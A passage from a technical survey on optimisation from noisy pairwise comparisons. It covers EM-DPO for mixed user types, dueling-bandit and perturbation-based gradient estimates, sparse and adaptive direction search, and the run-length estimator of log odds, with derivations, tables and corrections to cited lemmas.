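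The experiment tested the idea with three simulated personalities. Two had exactly opposite weights and made up 30% of users each, and the third made up 40%. Each user made one choice from two or three phrases. The proposed algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each user's probable type and training a separate model for each type. The table gives the best model's accuracy for each personality.

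| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on pooled pairs | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The two opposite personalities cancel in the average weights, leaving only the third. So ordinary DPO did fairly well for users with the third personality but barely better than chance for the other 60%. Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposed groups, but it stayed far below the accuracy reached when users' types were known. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since each choice from three options shows that one beat two others.

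If each person answers many varied pairwise questions, a third option is unnecessary, because each person's weights can be identified in the same way as a single judge's. But each person must answer at least as many varied questions as there are features, which is unrealistic when a person answers five questions and the model has 2,880 features. Grouping people into a few types reduces the number of questions each person must answer, but the grouping can be wrong. In the digital-twin experiment, an algorithm with two types did better than the pooled logistic fit, while three or five types did worse than two. The sign estimator outperformed them all without using information about who gave which answer.

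Echenique, Fallah and colleagues add response times to single pairwise choices. They model a decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster answers. Under this model, the choices and times together identify the population's average preference, even when the labelers are anonymous. Response times take almost no extra effort to collect, but a slow answer can also come from a long text or a distracted reader.

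## Gradient estimates from random perturbations

In the last three sections the pairs came from a data set, and several estimates pointed in the right direction only if the feature differences followed a suitable distribution. An algorithm that chooses its own pairs can draw the differences from such a distribution. It picks a random direction, asks the judge to compare points along it, and multiplies the outcome by the direction. The average of many of these products estimates the gradient of utility at the current point.

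Let w be the current point, a list of d numbers, and let f(w) be its utility, where the function f may now be curved. The direction u is a random vector of length 1, with all directions equally likely.

### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

Yue and Joachims call their algorithm from the first section Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD). It steps along u if the new point w + δu beats w. The step is proportional to X·u, where X is 1 if the new point wins and 0 otherwise. Two lemmas determine the average step.

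Write p(w′) for the probability that a point w′ beats the current point w. For a given u, the mean of X is p(w + δu), so

E[X·u] = E[p(w + δu)·u].

This is Lemma 1. Yue and Joachims state it for 1 − p, the probability that the current point wins, which only reverses the sign because u averages to zero. Lemma 2 turns the right-hand side into a gradient:

E[p(w + δu)·u] = (δ/d)·∇p̂(w),

where p̂(w) is the average of p over the ball of radius δ around w. The case d = 1 shows why. There u is +1 or −1 and the ball is the interval from w − δ to w + δ. Shifting the interval slightly to the right adds win probabilities at its right end and drops them at its left end, so the slope of the average is (p(w + δ) − p(w − δ))/(2δ). That is E[p(w + δu)·u] divided by δ. In more dimensions, shifting a ball adds points on one side of its surface and drops them on the other, and Stokes' theorem adds up the changes.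 The factor d/δ is the ball's surface area divided by its volume. Yue and Joachims adapt the identity from work by Abraham Flaxman and colleagues on functions whose values an algorithm can observe directly.

So (d/δ)·X·u is an unbiased estimate of ∇p̂(w) for every δ. DBGD leaves out the factor d/δ, which only rescales the step size. If w + δu falls outside the permitted region, the algorithm tests the nearest permitted point, and the lemmas still hold if the definition of p includes the same adjustment.

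In this gradient the opponent stays fixed at w while the challenger moves. Each step therefore climbs a slightly different function, the chance of beating the present point. By the chain rule, the gradient of p at w′ is σ′(f(w′) − f(w))·∇f(w′), so ∇p̂(w) is the average of this expression over the ball. As δ shrinks, every w′ in the ball approaches w, and the average approaches

σ′(0)·∇f(w).

For the logistic link at temperature τ, the factor is 1/(4τ). For small δ, the average DBGD step is therefore approximately proportional to the utility gradient.

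### Two regimes for a symmetric pair

Later algorithms often compare w + δu with w − δu and use the outcome y = ±1. If utility is close to linear between the two points, their utility gap is about 2δu·∇f. Then y·u is a signed feature difference, up to the factor 2δ, and ∇f takes the place of θ*. Random directions u are rotationally symmetric, so the symmetry proof from the section on signed feature differences applies. The average of y·u therefore points along the gradient for every increasing link, and the link affects only the average's length.

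For the logistic link the mean outcome is tanh(δu·∇f/τ). Let u₁ be the component of u along the gradient. Then

E[y·u] = E[tanh(δ‖∇f‖u₁/τ)·u₁]·∇f/‖∇f‖.

When noise dominates, the argument of tanh is small and tanh(z) is nearly z. The squares of the d components of u sum to 1, so E[u₁²] = 1/d, and

E[y·u] ≈ (δ/(τd))·∇f.

When there is no noise, tanh becomes the sign function, and

E[y·u] = E|u₁|·∇f/‖∇f‖, with E|u₁| ≈ √(2/(πd)).

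The first average is proportional to the gradient, and the second is proportional to the normalized gradient, which has length 1 however steep the slope is. A later section covers ways to recover the gradient's magnitude exactly.

For d = 10, δ = 0.1, τ = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the mean of y·u has length 0.01 with noisy answers and 0.259 with noiseless ones. Each product y·u has length 1, so even if the answers were coin tosses, the average of n products would have a typical length of 1/√n. This sampling noise falls to the length of the mean after about 10,000 comparisons with noisy answers and 15 with noiseless ones. Reducing it to a tenth of that length takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in both cases. The table shows the transition between the two regimes for d = 10 and a linear utility.

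| δ‖∇f‖/τ | Length of E[y·u] | Noise-dominated formula | Comparisons to match the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.1 | 116 |
| 3 | 0.193 | 0.3 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 1 | 16 |
| No noise | 0.259 | – | 15 |

DBGD's rule needs about eight times as many comparisons as the symmetric pair when noise dominates, or 80,000 in the example. A factor of four comes from comparing points that are δ apart instead of 2δ. The other factor of two comes from staying put when the neighbour loses, when the algorithm could step away from it.

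The regimes also differ when each comparison goes to a different person. If noise dominates and everyone has the same temperature, the average estimate is proportional to the population's average gradient, as with the near-ties in the previous section. Without noise, it is proportional to the average of people's normalized gradients, so each person has the same influence regardless of how strong their preferences are.

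Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Dueling Convex Optimization*, give an example of how comparisons that don't record the size of a preference can favor the worse option. Suppose 99% of judges prefer option 2 by 0.01 and the rest prefer option 1. Option 2 wins 99% of the comparisons whether the minority's preference has size 0.1 or 1, but if the size is 1, option 1 has the higher average utility.

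### The constant for noiseless comparisons

For a single judge who never errs, Saha and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that E[y·u] equals c/√d times the normalized gradient, for a universal constant c between 1/20 and 1. The exact value is available from the distribution of one coordinate on a sphere:

E|u₁| = Γ(d/2)/(√π·Γ((d + 1)/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Multiplying by √d gives c.

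| d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0.900 | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.798 |

The stated interval is therefore correct, but its lower end is very loose, and c depends slightly on d. The upper end follows from E|u₁| ≤ √E[u₁²] = 1/√d. For the lower end, Saha and colleagues show that |u₁| is at least 1/(4√d) with probability at least 1/5, so c is at least 1/20. This bound is enough for a convergence proof, where only the order of magnitude matters, but it is a poor guide to sample size because the number of comparisons grows as 1/c². In the ten-dimensional example, using c = 1/20 would give 4,000 comparisons instead of 15.

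### Links that are flat or steep at zero

A small perturbation produces a small utility gap, so the estimate depends on how the link behaves near zero. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, classify links by a degree, written k here. Near zero, the mean outcome s(t) = 2σ(t) − 1 behaves like a·sign(t)·|t|^k for some a > 0. The logistic link has k = 1 and a = 1/(2τ). A link with k above 1 is flat at zero, so judges decide near-ties almost at random. A link with k = 0 jumps at zero, as it does for a noiseless judge.

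For a linear utility, substituting this form into the average gives

E[y·u] = a·(2δ)^k·E[|u₁|^(k+1)]·‖∇f‖^(k−1)·∇f.

The direction is right for every k, and the length is proportional to the k-th power of the gradient's length. At k = 1 and k = 0 the formula reduces to the two regimes above. The next table again uses d = 10, δ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1.

| Mean outcome for a small gap t > 0 | k | Length of E[y·u] | Comparisons to match the noise |
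|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.259 | 15 |
| √t | 1/2 | 0.070 | 206 |
| t/2 | 1 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| t³ | 3 | 0.0002 | 25,000,000 |

Halving δ multiplies the number of comparisons by 4^k, which is 64 for the cubic link. The factor is much smaller for steep links; for the square root it is 2. Saha and colleagues assume k ≥ 1 and treat the sign function separately, so their theorems don't cover steep links such as the square root.

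Their Lemma 11 covers curved utilities, but its result is weaker than proportionality. It gives a lower bound on the average step's progress towards the best point. This bound contains ‖∇f‖ to the power 2k − 1, whereas the formula above has the power k − 1. The extra k appears because the proof shrinks δ in proportion to the gradient.

Two details of the lemma need correcting. For k = 1, the lemma multiplies the smoothed gradient by 4δa/d, but with an exactly linear link the factor is 2δa/d. This agrees with δ/(τd) for a = 1/(2τ). The proof counts a factor of two twice. The proof also averages the gradient over the surface of the ball, whereas the identity behind Lemma 2 of Yue and Joachims requires the average over the ball's interior.

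### Where the errors come from

Even with unlimited answers, smoothing makes the method estimate the average gradient over a ball of radius δ around w instead of the gradient at w. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the two differ by at most βδ. For a quadratic utility, the changes on opposite sides of the ball cancel, so there is no error. For other utilities with bounded third derivatives, the error is of order δ².

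Curvature also affects single comparisons, because a point that lies uphill according to the gradient may still have lower utility. Consider f(w) = w₁ + w₂ − w₂² at the origin, where the gradient is (1, 1), and suppose the judge never errs. With δ = 1, comparing the origin with random neighbours gives an average of about (0.49, 0.27), which is 16.5 degrees from the gradient. The second component is too small because the −w₂² term makes some neighbours with a large second coordinate lose to the origin. At δ = 0.1 the error is 0.14 degrees. The symmetric pair has no error at any δ here, because the squared term cancels in f(δu) − f(−δu) = 2δ(u₁ + u₂).

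For noiseless symmetric pairs, Saha and colleagues bound the effect of curvature without assuming that a second derivative exists. They show in Theorem 3 that the mean of y·u, measured along any direction, differs from its ideal value by at most 2λ, where λ is βδ√d/‖∇f‖ up to a logarithmic factor. The signal is only about 0.8/√d, so the bound is informative only when δ is well below ‖∇f‖/(βd). This requirement is strict in high dimensions and unnecessary for a quadratic utility.

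A nonlinear link distorts the direction only together with curvature. In the example, the quadratic term is the same for u and −u, so it would cancel if the link were linear. At a high temperature, the logistic link is nearly linear over the relevant gaps, so even the one-sided comparisons would give almost the right direction.

Sampling noise is usually the largest error. When noise dominates, one estimates the gradient itself by multiplying y·u by τd/δ, and the typical error after n comparisons is τd/(δ√n). Reducing δ lowers the bias but raises this error. If the bias is of order δ², the best δ shrinks like n^(−1/6) and the total error like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. If the bias is of order βδ, the total error shrinks like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many. This trade-off disappears if judges never err, or err at a fixed rate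 whatever the gap, because their answers are equally reliable at any δ.

Under the logistic link, no other unbiased estimate can reduce this noise. One answer gives Fisher information of at most 1/(4τ²) about the utility gap. Two points within δ of w are at most 2δ apart, so the answer gives at most δ²/τ² about the gradient, summed over all d directions. The total mean squared error after n answers is therefore at least τ²d²/(δ²n), even if the information is spread evenly across directions. The rescaled average of y·u attains this bound when noise dominates.

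### Choosing among more than two points

Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences*, study how much an algorithm gains from asking about several pairs at once. With m pairs per round, where m is at most d, it averages the m products and needs about 1/m as many rounds. The judges still compare about as many pairs in total, so this saves waiting time but not human effort.

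If a judge instead picks the best of m points, the number of questions falls by a factor of about log m. The algorithm draws a few random directions, three for m = 8, and offers all eight points reached by moving forwards or backwards along each of them. The chosen point beats the three points that differ from it in just one of these moves, and each win gives the sign for one direction, so one choice from eight yields three comparisons. No design can do much better, because a choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits. Saha and colleagues prove lower bounds that match this dependence on m for smooth, strongly convex problems, in which the function to be minimised curves upwards at least at a fixed rate.

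They assume that the judge picks the true best point with a fixed probability, so repeating a question soon reveals that point. They note that earlier work found no such gain under the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to several options. The information limit helps explain this. Under that model, the information that one choice gives about the gradient is the covariance of the chosen point's position, divided by τ². If all options lie within δ of w, this information, summed over the d directions, is again at most δ²/τ², however many options there are. A symmetric pair already comes close to this limit when noise dominates.

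### Sparse gradients

An estimator can do better if most components of the gradient are near zero. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) uses this in an algorithm called SCOBO. One of its motivating examples is an exoskeleton for people with impaired legs. The wearer can say which of two settings is more comfortable but can't reliably score either. A device may have many settings of which only a few affect comfort, and every comparison takes up the wearer's time.

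SCOBO compares w with points w + δu in m random directions. It then looks for the vector g that maximises

the sum of y·u·g over the m comparisons,

subject to two limits: g has length at most 1, and the absolute values of its components sum to at most √s. A gradient direction with at most s non-zero components satisfies both. Without the second limit, the solution would be the average of y·u rescaled to length 1. The second limit pulls every component towards zero and removes the small ones, which are mostly noise. The technique comes from one-bit compressed sensing, a method for reconstructing sparse signals from the signs of random measurements.

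Suppose each answer is correct with probability at least 1/2 + ν. According to Theorem 3.9 of Cai and colleagues, the estimate is within η of the normalized gradient with high probability if m is at least a constant times

s·log(2d/s)/(η⁴ν²).

With s = 10, increasing d from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of comparisons needed by only 43%. The number grows faster with the accuracy required. Halving η takes sixteen times as many comparisons, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many samples.

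The proof takes δ small enough that, in at least half of all directions u, the slope outweighs the curvature and the true winner matches the sign of u·∇f. In the other directions, the recorded answer matches that sign at least half the time. Curvature therefore reduces the judges' advantage over a coin toss by at most half.

However, the compressed-sensing theorem requires errors that are independent of the direction, and errors from curvature depend on it. The prescribed δ also does not shrink with η, so the theorem seems to imply that a fixed radius is enough for any accuracy. High accuracy requires a smaller δ than the theorem states. In the two-dimensional example above, the prescription allows δ = 0.5, but the average of noiseless answers is then 4 degrees off however many comparisons one collects.

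The theorem also requires an error rate that does not depend on the utility gap, which excludes the logistic link. Cai and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to extending their theory. The estimator should still work, since the average of y·u keeps its direction under any increasing link when utility is linear. But in a typical direction, a logistic judge's probability of answering correctly exceeds 1/2 by only about δ‖∇f‖/(4τ√d). Substituting this excess for ν suggests that the number of comparisons again includes a factor of d, although sparsity would still make it much smaller than d².

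### Searching for the direction

Random directions are convenient, but they use more comparisons than necessary if the judge never errs. With such a judge, averaging takes about 1.6·d/ε² comparisons to find the normalized gradient to within ε. The method in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) chooses each direction based on earlier answers and needs only about d·log(1/ε). The best previous method the paper cites took d²·log d comparisons for a fixed accuracy.

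Their algorithm starts with d random directions at right angles to each other. It makes one query per direction, reverses the directions that point downhill, and adds them up. In high dimensions the sum typically lies about 37 degrees from the gradient, compared with about 51 degrees for d independent random directions. The algorithm then rotates the coordinates so that this sum becomes the first axis.

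For every other axis i, the algorithm searches for the ratio of the gradient's i-th component to its first. Comparing w with a point in the direction (β, −1) in the plane of the two axes shows whether the ratio is below or above β, apart from a small error due to curvature. The algorithm doubles β until it has an upper bound, then repeatedly halves the interval. Because the first component is a good share of the gradient's length, most ratios are about 1/√d or smaller. Finding each to within ε/√d takes about log(1/ε) comparisons, without an additional log d term.

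Tao and colleagues prove that this order is optimal, because there are roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) distinguishable directions and each answer can at best halve the number of candidates.

In experiments on a standard curved test function in 100 dimensions, the algorithm used an average of 926 comparisons for a target accuracy ε of 0.2 and 1,321 for 0.01. Each halving of ε took about one more comparison per dimension. The results were more accurate than required, with an average error of 0.007 at the target of 0.2. Averaging random directions would need about 3 million comparisons to reach that average error.

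In theory, checking a proposed direction is easier than estimating one. Tao and colleagues give a randomized test that decides whether a given vector is within ε of the normalized gradient or more than 2ε away, with a number of comparisons that does not depend on d. The test counts how often the answers to randomly chosen questions go one way, which is at least 80% of the time if the vector is close and at most 77.5% if it is far. These rates are so close that, by their formula, the test needs 3,516 comparisons to succeed with probability two-thirds. Estimating the direction from scratch takes fewer comparisons in 100 dimensions, and at the measured rates the test takes fewer only above about 380 dimensions.

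All these counts assume perfect answers. As in the binary search from the first section, repeating questions can compensate for errors. At a fixed error rate, this adds only a moderate factor. Under the logistic link, however, the search loses its advantage because it compares points whose utilities get closer and closer. Near the end, the utility gap is about δ‖∇f‖ε/√d, and distinguishing it from zero takes on the order of dτ²/(δ²‖∇f‖²ε²) repetitions. Over d axes, the total is on the order of d²τ²/(δ²‖∇f‖²ε²) comparisons, the same order as averaging y·u over random directions.

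## Removing the bias by inverting the link

The average of y·u over random directions recovers the direction of a gradient, but it recovers the length only when utility gaps are small relative to the noise. Someone who knows the link and the temperature can also recover the length if the judge compares the same pair several times. The share of wins estimates the win probability p, and the inverse link turns p into the utility gap τσ⁻¹(p), which is τ log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic link. The share of wins is an unbiased estimate of p, but the gap computed from it is biased because the inverse link is curved.

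### The bias of the plug-in estimate

Suppose the judge compares a pair M times and the first option wins a share p̂ of the votes. The plug-in estimate puts p̂ in place of p. Write g for the inverse link and set τ = 1. Near p,

g(p̂) ≈ g(p) + g′(p)(p̂ − p) + ½g″(p)(p̂ − p)².

The middle term averages to zero, and (p̂ − p)² averages to p(1 − p)/M. For the logistic link g″(p) = (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²), so the bias is about

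(2p − 1)/(2Mp(1 − p)).

At p = 0.7 and M = 10, this bias is 0.095, compared with a true gap of 0.847. The estimate exaggerates the gap whichever option is better.

The approximation ignores unanimous votes, which make the estimate infinite (see the first section). A common remedy is to clip p̂ to between 1/(2M) and 1 − 1/(2M), but then no estimate from ten votes can exceed log 19, or about 2.94. The table gives the exact mean of this clipped estimate for ten votes.

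| True gap | Mean estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 1.13 |
| 0.847 | 0.955 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.89 | 0.58 |

For gaps below about 1, the clipped estimate is close to proportional to the gap, with a scaling constant of 1.13. For large gaps, the cap makes the estimate much too small.

With M votes on a pair, the bias shrinks like 1/M and the sampling error like 1/√M. For 1,000 votes at p = 0.7, the bias is 0.001 and the standard error is 0.069, so the bias hardly matters here. It matters more when many estimates, each based on only a few votes, are averaged, because averaging reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

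### Why no fixed number of votes is enough

Suppose an analyst fixes M in advance and assigns a numerical estimate to every possible sequence of M answers. A sequence with k wins has probability p^k(1 − p)^(M−k). Multiplying each sequence's probability by its assigned estimate and adding the products gives the mean of the estimate, which is a polynomial in p of degree at most M. For the estimate to be unbiased, this polynomial would have to equal log(p/(1 − p)).

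It cannot. Differentiating the polynomial M + 1 times gives zero, while differentiating the log odds M + 1 times gives

M!·[1/(1 − p)^(M+1) + (−1)^M/p^(M+1)],

which is zero at p = 1/2 at most. The impossibility therefore holds even if the analyst knows that p lies in a narrow range.

The obstacle disappears if the number of votes can be random. *A debiased Bernoulli factory and unbiased estimation of a probability* (2025) proves that a random number of coin flips can give an unbiased estimate of any sufficiently smooth function of p with values strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover the log odds, because they are unbounded, but a simple stopping rule gives an unbiased estimate of them.

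### Comparing until the outcome changes

*Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) calls its method the run-length estimator. For the logistic link, it works as follows.

1. The judge compares the same pair repeatedly until the winner changes.
2. The analyst counts the answers before the change. Call this number K.
3. The estimate is τ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) if the first option won the run, and minus that amount if the second option did.

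The sum in the third step is the harmonic number H_K. For example, if the first option wins three times and then loses, the estimate after four comparisons is 1.83τ. A long run of wins suggests a large gap, and H_K grows like the logarithm of K, just as the gap grows like the logarithm of the odds.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, start from the series −log(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …. Subtracting the same series with 1 − p in place of p gives

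log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (1/m)·(p^m − (1 − p)^m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, ….

Each term has an unbiased estimate based on a score that is +1 if the first option won all of the first m comparisons, −1 if the second option won them all, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is p^m − (1 − p)^m. The full estimator weights each score by 1/m and sums over m. The scores up to m = K are all +1 or all −1, and later scores are zero because the outcome has changed, so the sum is ±H_K. Taking the expectation term by term is valid because the series converges absolutely.

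Definition 3.1 correctly gives the building blocks as p^m − (1 − p)^m, but the paper's introduction misprints them as the product p^m(1 − p)^m. The product can't be right because it stays the same when the two options are swapped, whereas the utility gap changes sign.

For p = 0.7 and τ = 1, the possible results are:

| Run length | Size of estimate | Chance first option won the run | Chance second option did |
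|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.147 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.103 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| 5 or more | at least 2.28 | 0.168 | 0.002 |

Runs of length one cancel out, because a win followed by a loss is as likely as a loss followed by a win. Longer runs favour the first option, and the overall average is exactly 0.847.

### Cost and variance

The first n answers all agree with probability p^n + (1 − p)^n. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of comparisons,

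E[N] = 1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p.

At p = 0.7 this is 3.76. For a utility gap Δ and temperature τ, it equals 1 + e^(Δ/τ) + e^(−Δ/τ), which grows exponentially once Δ exceeds τ.

Chayti and colleagues write the mean square of the estimate as an infinite series and bound it by 13τ²(1 + κ)², where κ is the largest possible gap divided by τ. The series also has a closed form. It involves the function Li₂(p) = Σ p^m/m², which satisfies Li₂(p) + Li₂(1 − p) = π²/6 − log p·log(1 − p). The variance comes out as

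τ²·(π²/6 + log p·log(1 − p)),

which always lies between 1.64τ² and 2.13τ².

| Gap/τ | Win probability | Comparisons on average | Standard deviation/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 4.1 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 21 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 149 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,027 | 1.28 |

As one option comes to win nearly every time, the estimate requires more comparisons but is no less accurate. Much of this increase is unavoidable because, by a bound of Jacob Wolfowitz, the variance of any unbiased estimate of the gap multiplied by the expected number of comparisons is at least τ²/(p(1 − p)). The run-length estimator is 58% to 63% efficient relative to this bound.

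Older stopping rules are more efficient. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) fits models of human behaviour that can simulate responses but can't compute their probabilities. For each recorded response, the method draws simulated responses until one matches. If this takes N draws, −H_(N−1) is an unbiased estimate of the log probability. To estimate log odds, one can apply the rule twice, comparing until the first win and then, with fresh comparisons, until the first loss. Subtracting the second result from the first gives an unbiased estimate of log p − log(1 − p).

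At p = 0.7, using two separate streams takes 4.76 comparisons on average, one more than the run-length estimator, but lowers the variance from 2.07τ² to 1.22τ². The run-length estimator is noisier because its first answer determines the sign of the estimate.

*Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) continues one stream to its r-th win and the other to its r-th loss. For r of at least 2, the variance is below τ²/(r − 5/4) for every p, and the expected number of comparisons is r/(p(1 − p)). With r = 10, the method is at least 87% efficient. It suits an analyst who wants an accurate estimate of one gap. For an algorithm that moves on after a few comparisons, the run-length estimator is a better fit.

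Chayti and colleagues also test a version that may stop before the outcome changes. It draws a random stopping point in advance and gives later terms more weight to compensate. In their simulations it used about 70% as many comparisons, and its mean square was about 10% larger. However, the extra weights occasionally produce enormous estimates.

### Averaging over people

Unbiased estimates can be averaged over people who want different things. In the earlier example, one third of a population preferred A by 5 and two thirds preferred B by 2, so on average A was ahead by 0.33, but fitting the pooled answers put B ahead by 0.36.

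Suppose each person compares A and B ten times, and an analyst averages the clipped plug-in estimates. The estimates for A's supporters average 2.89 instead of 5 because of the cap, while those for B's supporters average 2.06. The overall average puts B ahead by 0.41, and surveying more people does not correct this error. With the run-length estimator, each person's estimate is right on average, so the population average converges to 0.33 in favour of A.

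But an average supporter of A must answer the same question 149 times. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which lengthens the runs and exaggerates the gap. Asking a different person each time avoids this problem but brings back the pooled win rate and its error.

### Which links allow the method

For another link, the coefficients 1/m change to numbers c_m, and the estimate becomes ±τ(c₁ + … + c_K). This requires an expansion

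σ⁻¹(p) = Σ c_m·(p^m − (1 − p)^m)

that converges fast enough. A series in powers of p converges on a disc around 0 in the complex plane, and a series in powers of 1 − p on a disc around 1. The inverse link must therefore extend to an analytic function, one with a convergent power series around each point, on the lens where the two discs overlap. Chayti and colleagues prove that this is sufficient if both discs have a radius r below 1 but above √α, where α is the largest win probability among the pairs compared. The lower limit on r also keeps the variance finite.

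The logistic, normal and Cauchy links all satisfy the condition for every α below 1. Under the Cauchy link, c_m approaches 1/π, so the estimate grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its logarithm. Cauchy noise is heavy-tailed, so the weaker option still wins occasionally when the gap is very large. A long run therefore implies a much larger gap than it would under the logistic link.

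Smoothness on the real line does not guarantee the expansion. Chayti and colleagues construct an increasing link whose inverse is smooth for every real p but becomes infinite at two complex points inside the lens, which rules out the expansion. For a noiseless judge, the link is a step function, which has no inverse.

Using the wrong temperature is harmless for many purposes. If the judge's temperature is τ′ and the analyst uses τ, the logistic estimate has mean (τ/τ′)Δ at every gap Δ, which is exactly proportional to the true gap. But using a link with the wrong shape distorts some gaps more than others. If the judge's answers flip 10% of the time, for example, a true gap of 4 gives an average estimate of 2.05, the value the logistic fit converged to earlier.

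### From gaps to gradients

Chayti and colleagues estimate a gradient at w by drawing a random unit direction u, applying the run-length estimator to the pair w + δu and w − δu, and multiplying the estimated gap by (d/(2δ))·u. The average of this product is exactly the gradient of the smoothed function, for any δ and any temperature, even where the utility has kinks. Inverting the link removes the distortion caused by combining a nonlinear link with curvature, leaving only the bias from smoothing.

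The noise is large because the variance of the estimated gap is about 2τ² however small the true gap is, and the factor d/(2δ) magnifies this noise. For d = 10, δ = 0.1, τ = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the sampling error falls to the length of the gradient only after about 16,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 for the plain average of y·u. That average is already proportional to the gradient when noise dominates, so removing the bias exactly takes about 60% more comparisons for the same relative accuracy.

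A larger δ helps until the gaps take too many comparisons to measure. For the largest gap that a given δ allows, the number of comparisons multiplied by the squared relative size of the estimate is lowest when that gap is about 1.5 times the temperature τ. Chayti and colleagues therefore cap δ in proportion to τ.

### Upper and lower bounds

The convergence theorem covers functions with kinks and many local optima. If the best point is at a kink, the gradients near it may not be small. For example, −|w| has slope +1 on one side of its peak and −1 on the other. The theorem's target is therefore a point where some weighted average of the gradients within radius r has length at most ε.

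Let L be the steepest slope and D the utility difference between the starting point and the best point, with D at least Lr. The main algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

d²L²D/(κ²rε³),

where κ is the smaller of a fixed constant and Lr/τ. The best known method with exact utility values needs about dL²D/(rε³) evaluations, so comparisons cost an extra factor of d/κ². In high dimensions a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the true utility difference is small. An algorithm that sees exact values therefore gets small estimates with little noise. The noise in a comparison-based estimate stays near τ in every direction.

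In the other direction, Chayti and colleagues prove that every comparison-based method needs at least a constant times

d²τ²/(ε²r²)

comparisons in the worst case, even for smooth utilities with a single peak. In their hard examples the utility is a rounded hill whose centre is hidden in one of 2^d places. Finding a nearly flat point requires locating the centre, which means learning d coordinates. The information limit from the previous section applies here too, so the required number grows as d².

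When the judge is noisy, κ equals Lr/τ and the upper bound becomes d²τ²D/(r³ε³). The two bounds then depend on d and τ in the same way but differ by a factor of D/(rε). This factor is constant on the hill examples, where the search starts near the peak. It is an open question whether a search that starts far away must need as many queries as the upper bound allows. A natural way to try to prove this is to hide many hills in sequence, but the lower bound gets weaker as hills are added, because reaching later hills takes queries farther out, which reveal more about the hidden directions.

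The lower bound shows how the required number of comparisons grows, but it is of little use for estimating actual sample sizes. Its constant contains a factor of 1/2²⁵, and at the smallest dimension the theorem allows, the bound is only about d/3 comparisons.

### Experiments with simulated judges

Chayti and colleagues computed a true objective value for each option and simulated the comparisons through a logistic link. The pendulum task was to swing a pendulum upright using a neural network with 16 parameters. With 400,000 comparisons, the main algorithm succeeded in two of three runs, lowering the objective from 6.9 to about 2. With 100,000 exact evaluations, it succeeded in one of three. The objective stayed above 6 with a simpler variant that takes plain gradient steps. With 66 parameters, neither comparisons nor exact values solved the task in the 20,000 steps allowed.

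In the regression task, a network with 49 parameters learned to predict the progression of diabetes. With about 180,000 comparisons, the main algorithm lowered the loss from 1.05 to 0.73, and the simpler variant lowered it to 0.70. Training on exact values instead lowered it to 0.48 with 120,000 evaluations. An ordinary linear fit has a loss of 0.56, so at this noise level the networks trained on comparisons did worse than the linear fit.

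On the same task, Chayti and colleagues made the comparisons nearly deterministic by dividing the temperature by 64, but kept δ fixed. Each estimate then took about 30,000 comparisons, so a budget of 200,000 allowed seven steps and the loss didn't move. With the cap on δ, the loss fell to between 0.63 and 0.66. Simulating the answers with a normal link, or with a temperature twice or half the assumed one, changed the final loss by at most 0.1.

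The last experiment compared several methods at 1/32 of the original temperature. The second task is a standard ten-parameter test function with a kinked, curved valley. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Regression | Test function |
|---|---|---|
| Run-length, main algorithm | 0.518 | 0.359 |
| Run-length, simpler variant | 0.503 | 0.348 |
| Plug-in, main algorithm | 0.509 | 0.344 |
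| Sign update | 0.493 | 0.346 |
| Exact values, main algorithm | 0.489 | 0.390 |

The biased plug-in estimate came within 0.01 of the simpler run-length variant on both tasks, but it ran inside the main algorithm, where it beat the run-length estimator by 0.009 and 0.015. The sign update, which moves along y·u and ignores magnitude, did slightly better on regression than the other comparison-based methods, but worse than exact values. Chayti and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below about 0.02, since each method had only three runs. They conclude that the experiments show no practical advantage of unbiasedness.

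The table of plug-in means suggests why. Over small and moderate gaps, the plug-in estimate is too large by a nearly constant factor, and tuning the step size compensates for it. The sign update also used a larger perturbation radius than the convergence theorem permits for the run-length method, and the work it needs per comparison doesn't increase with the gap.

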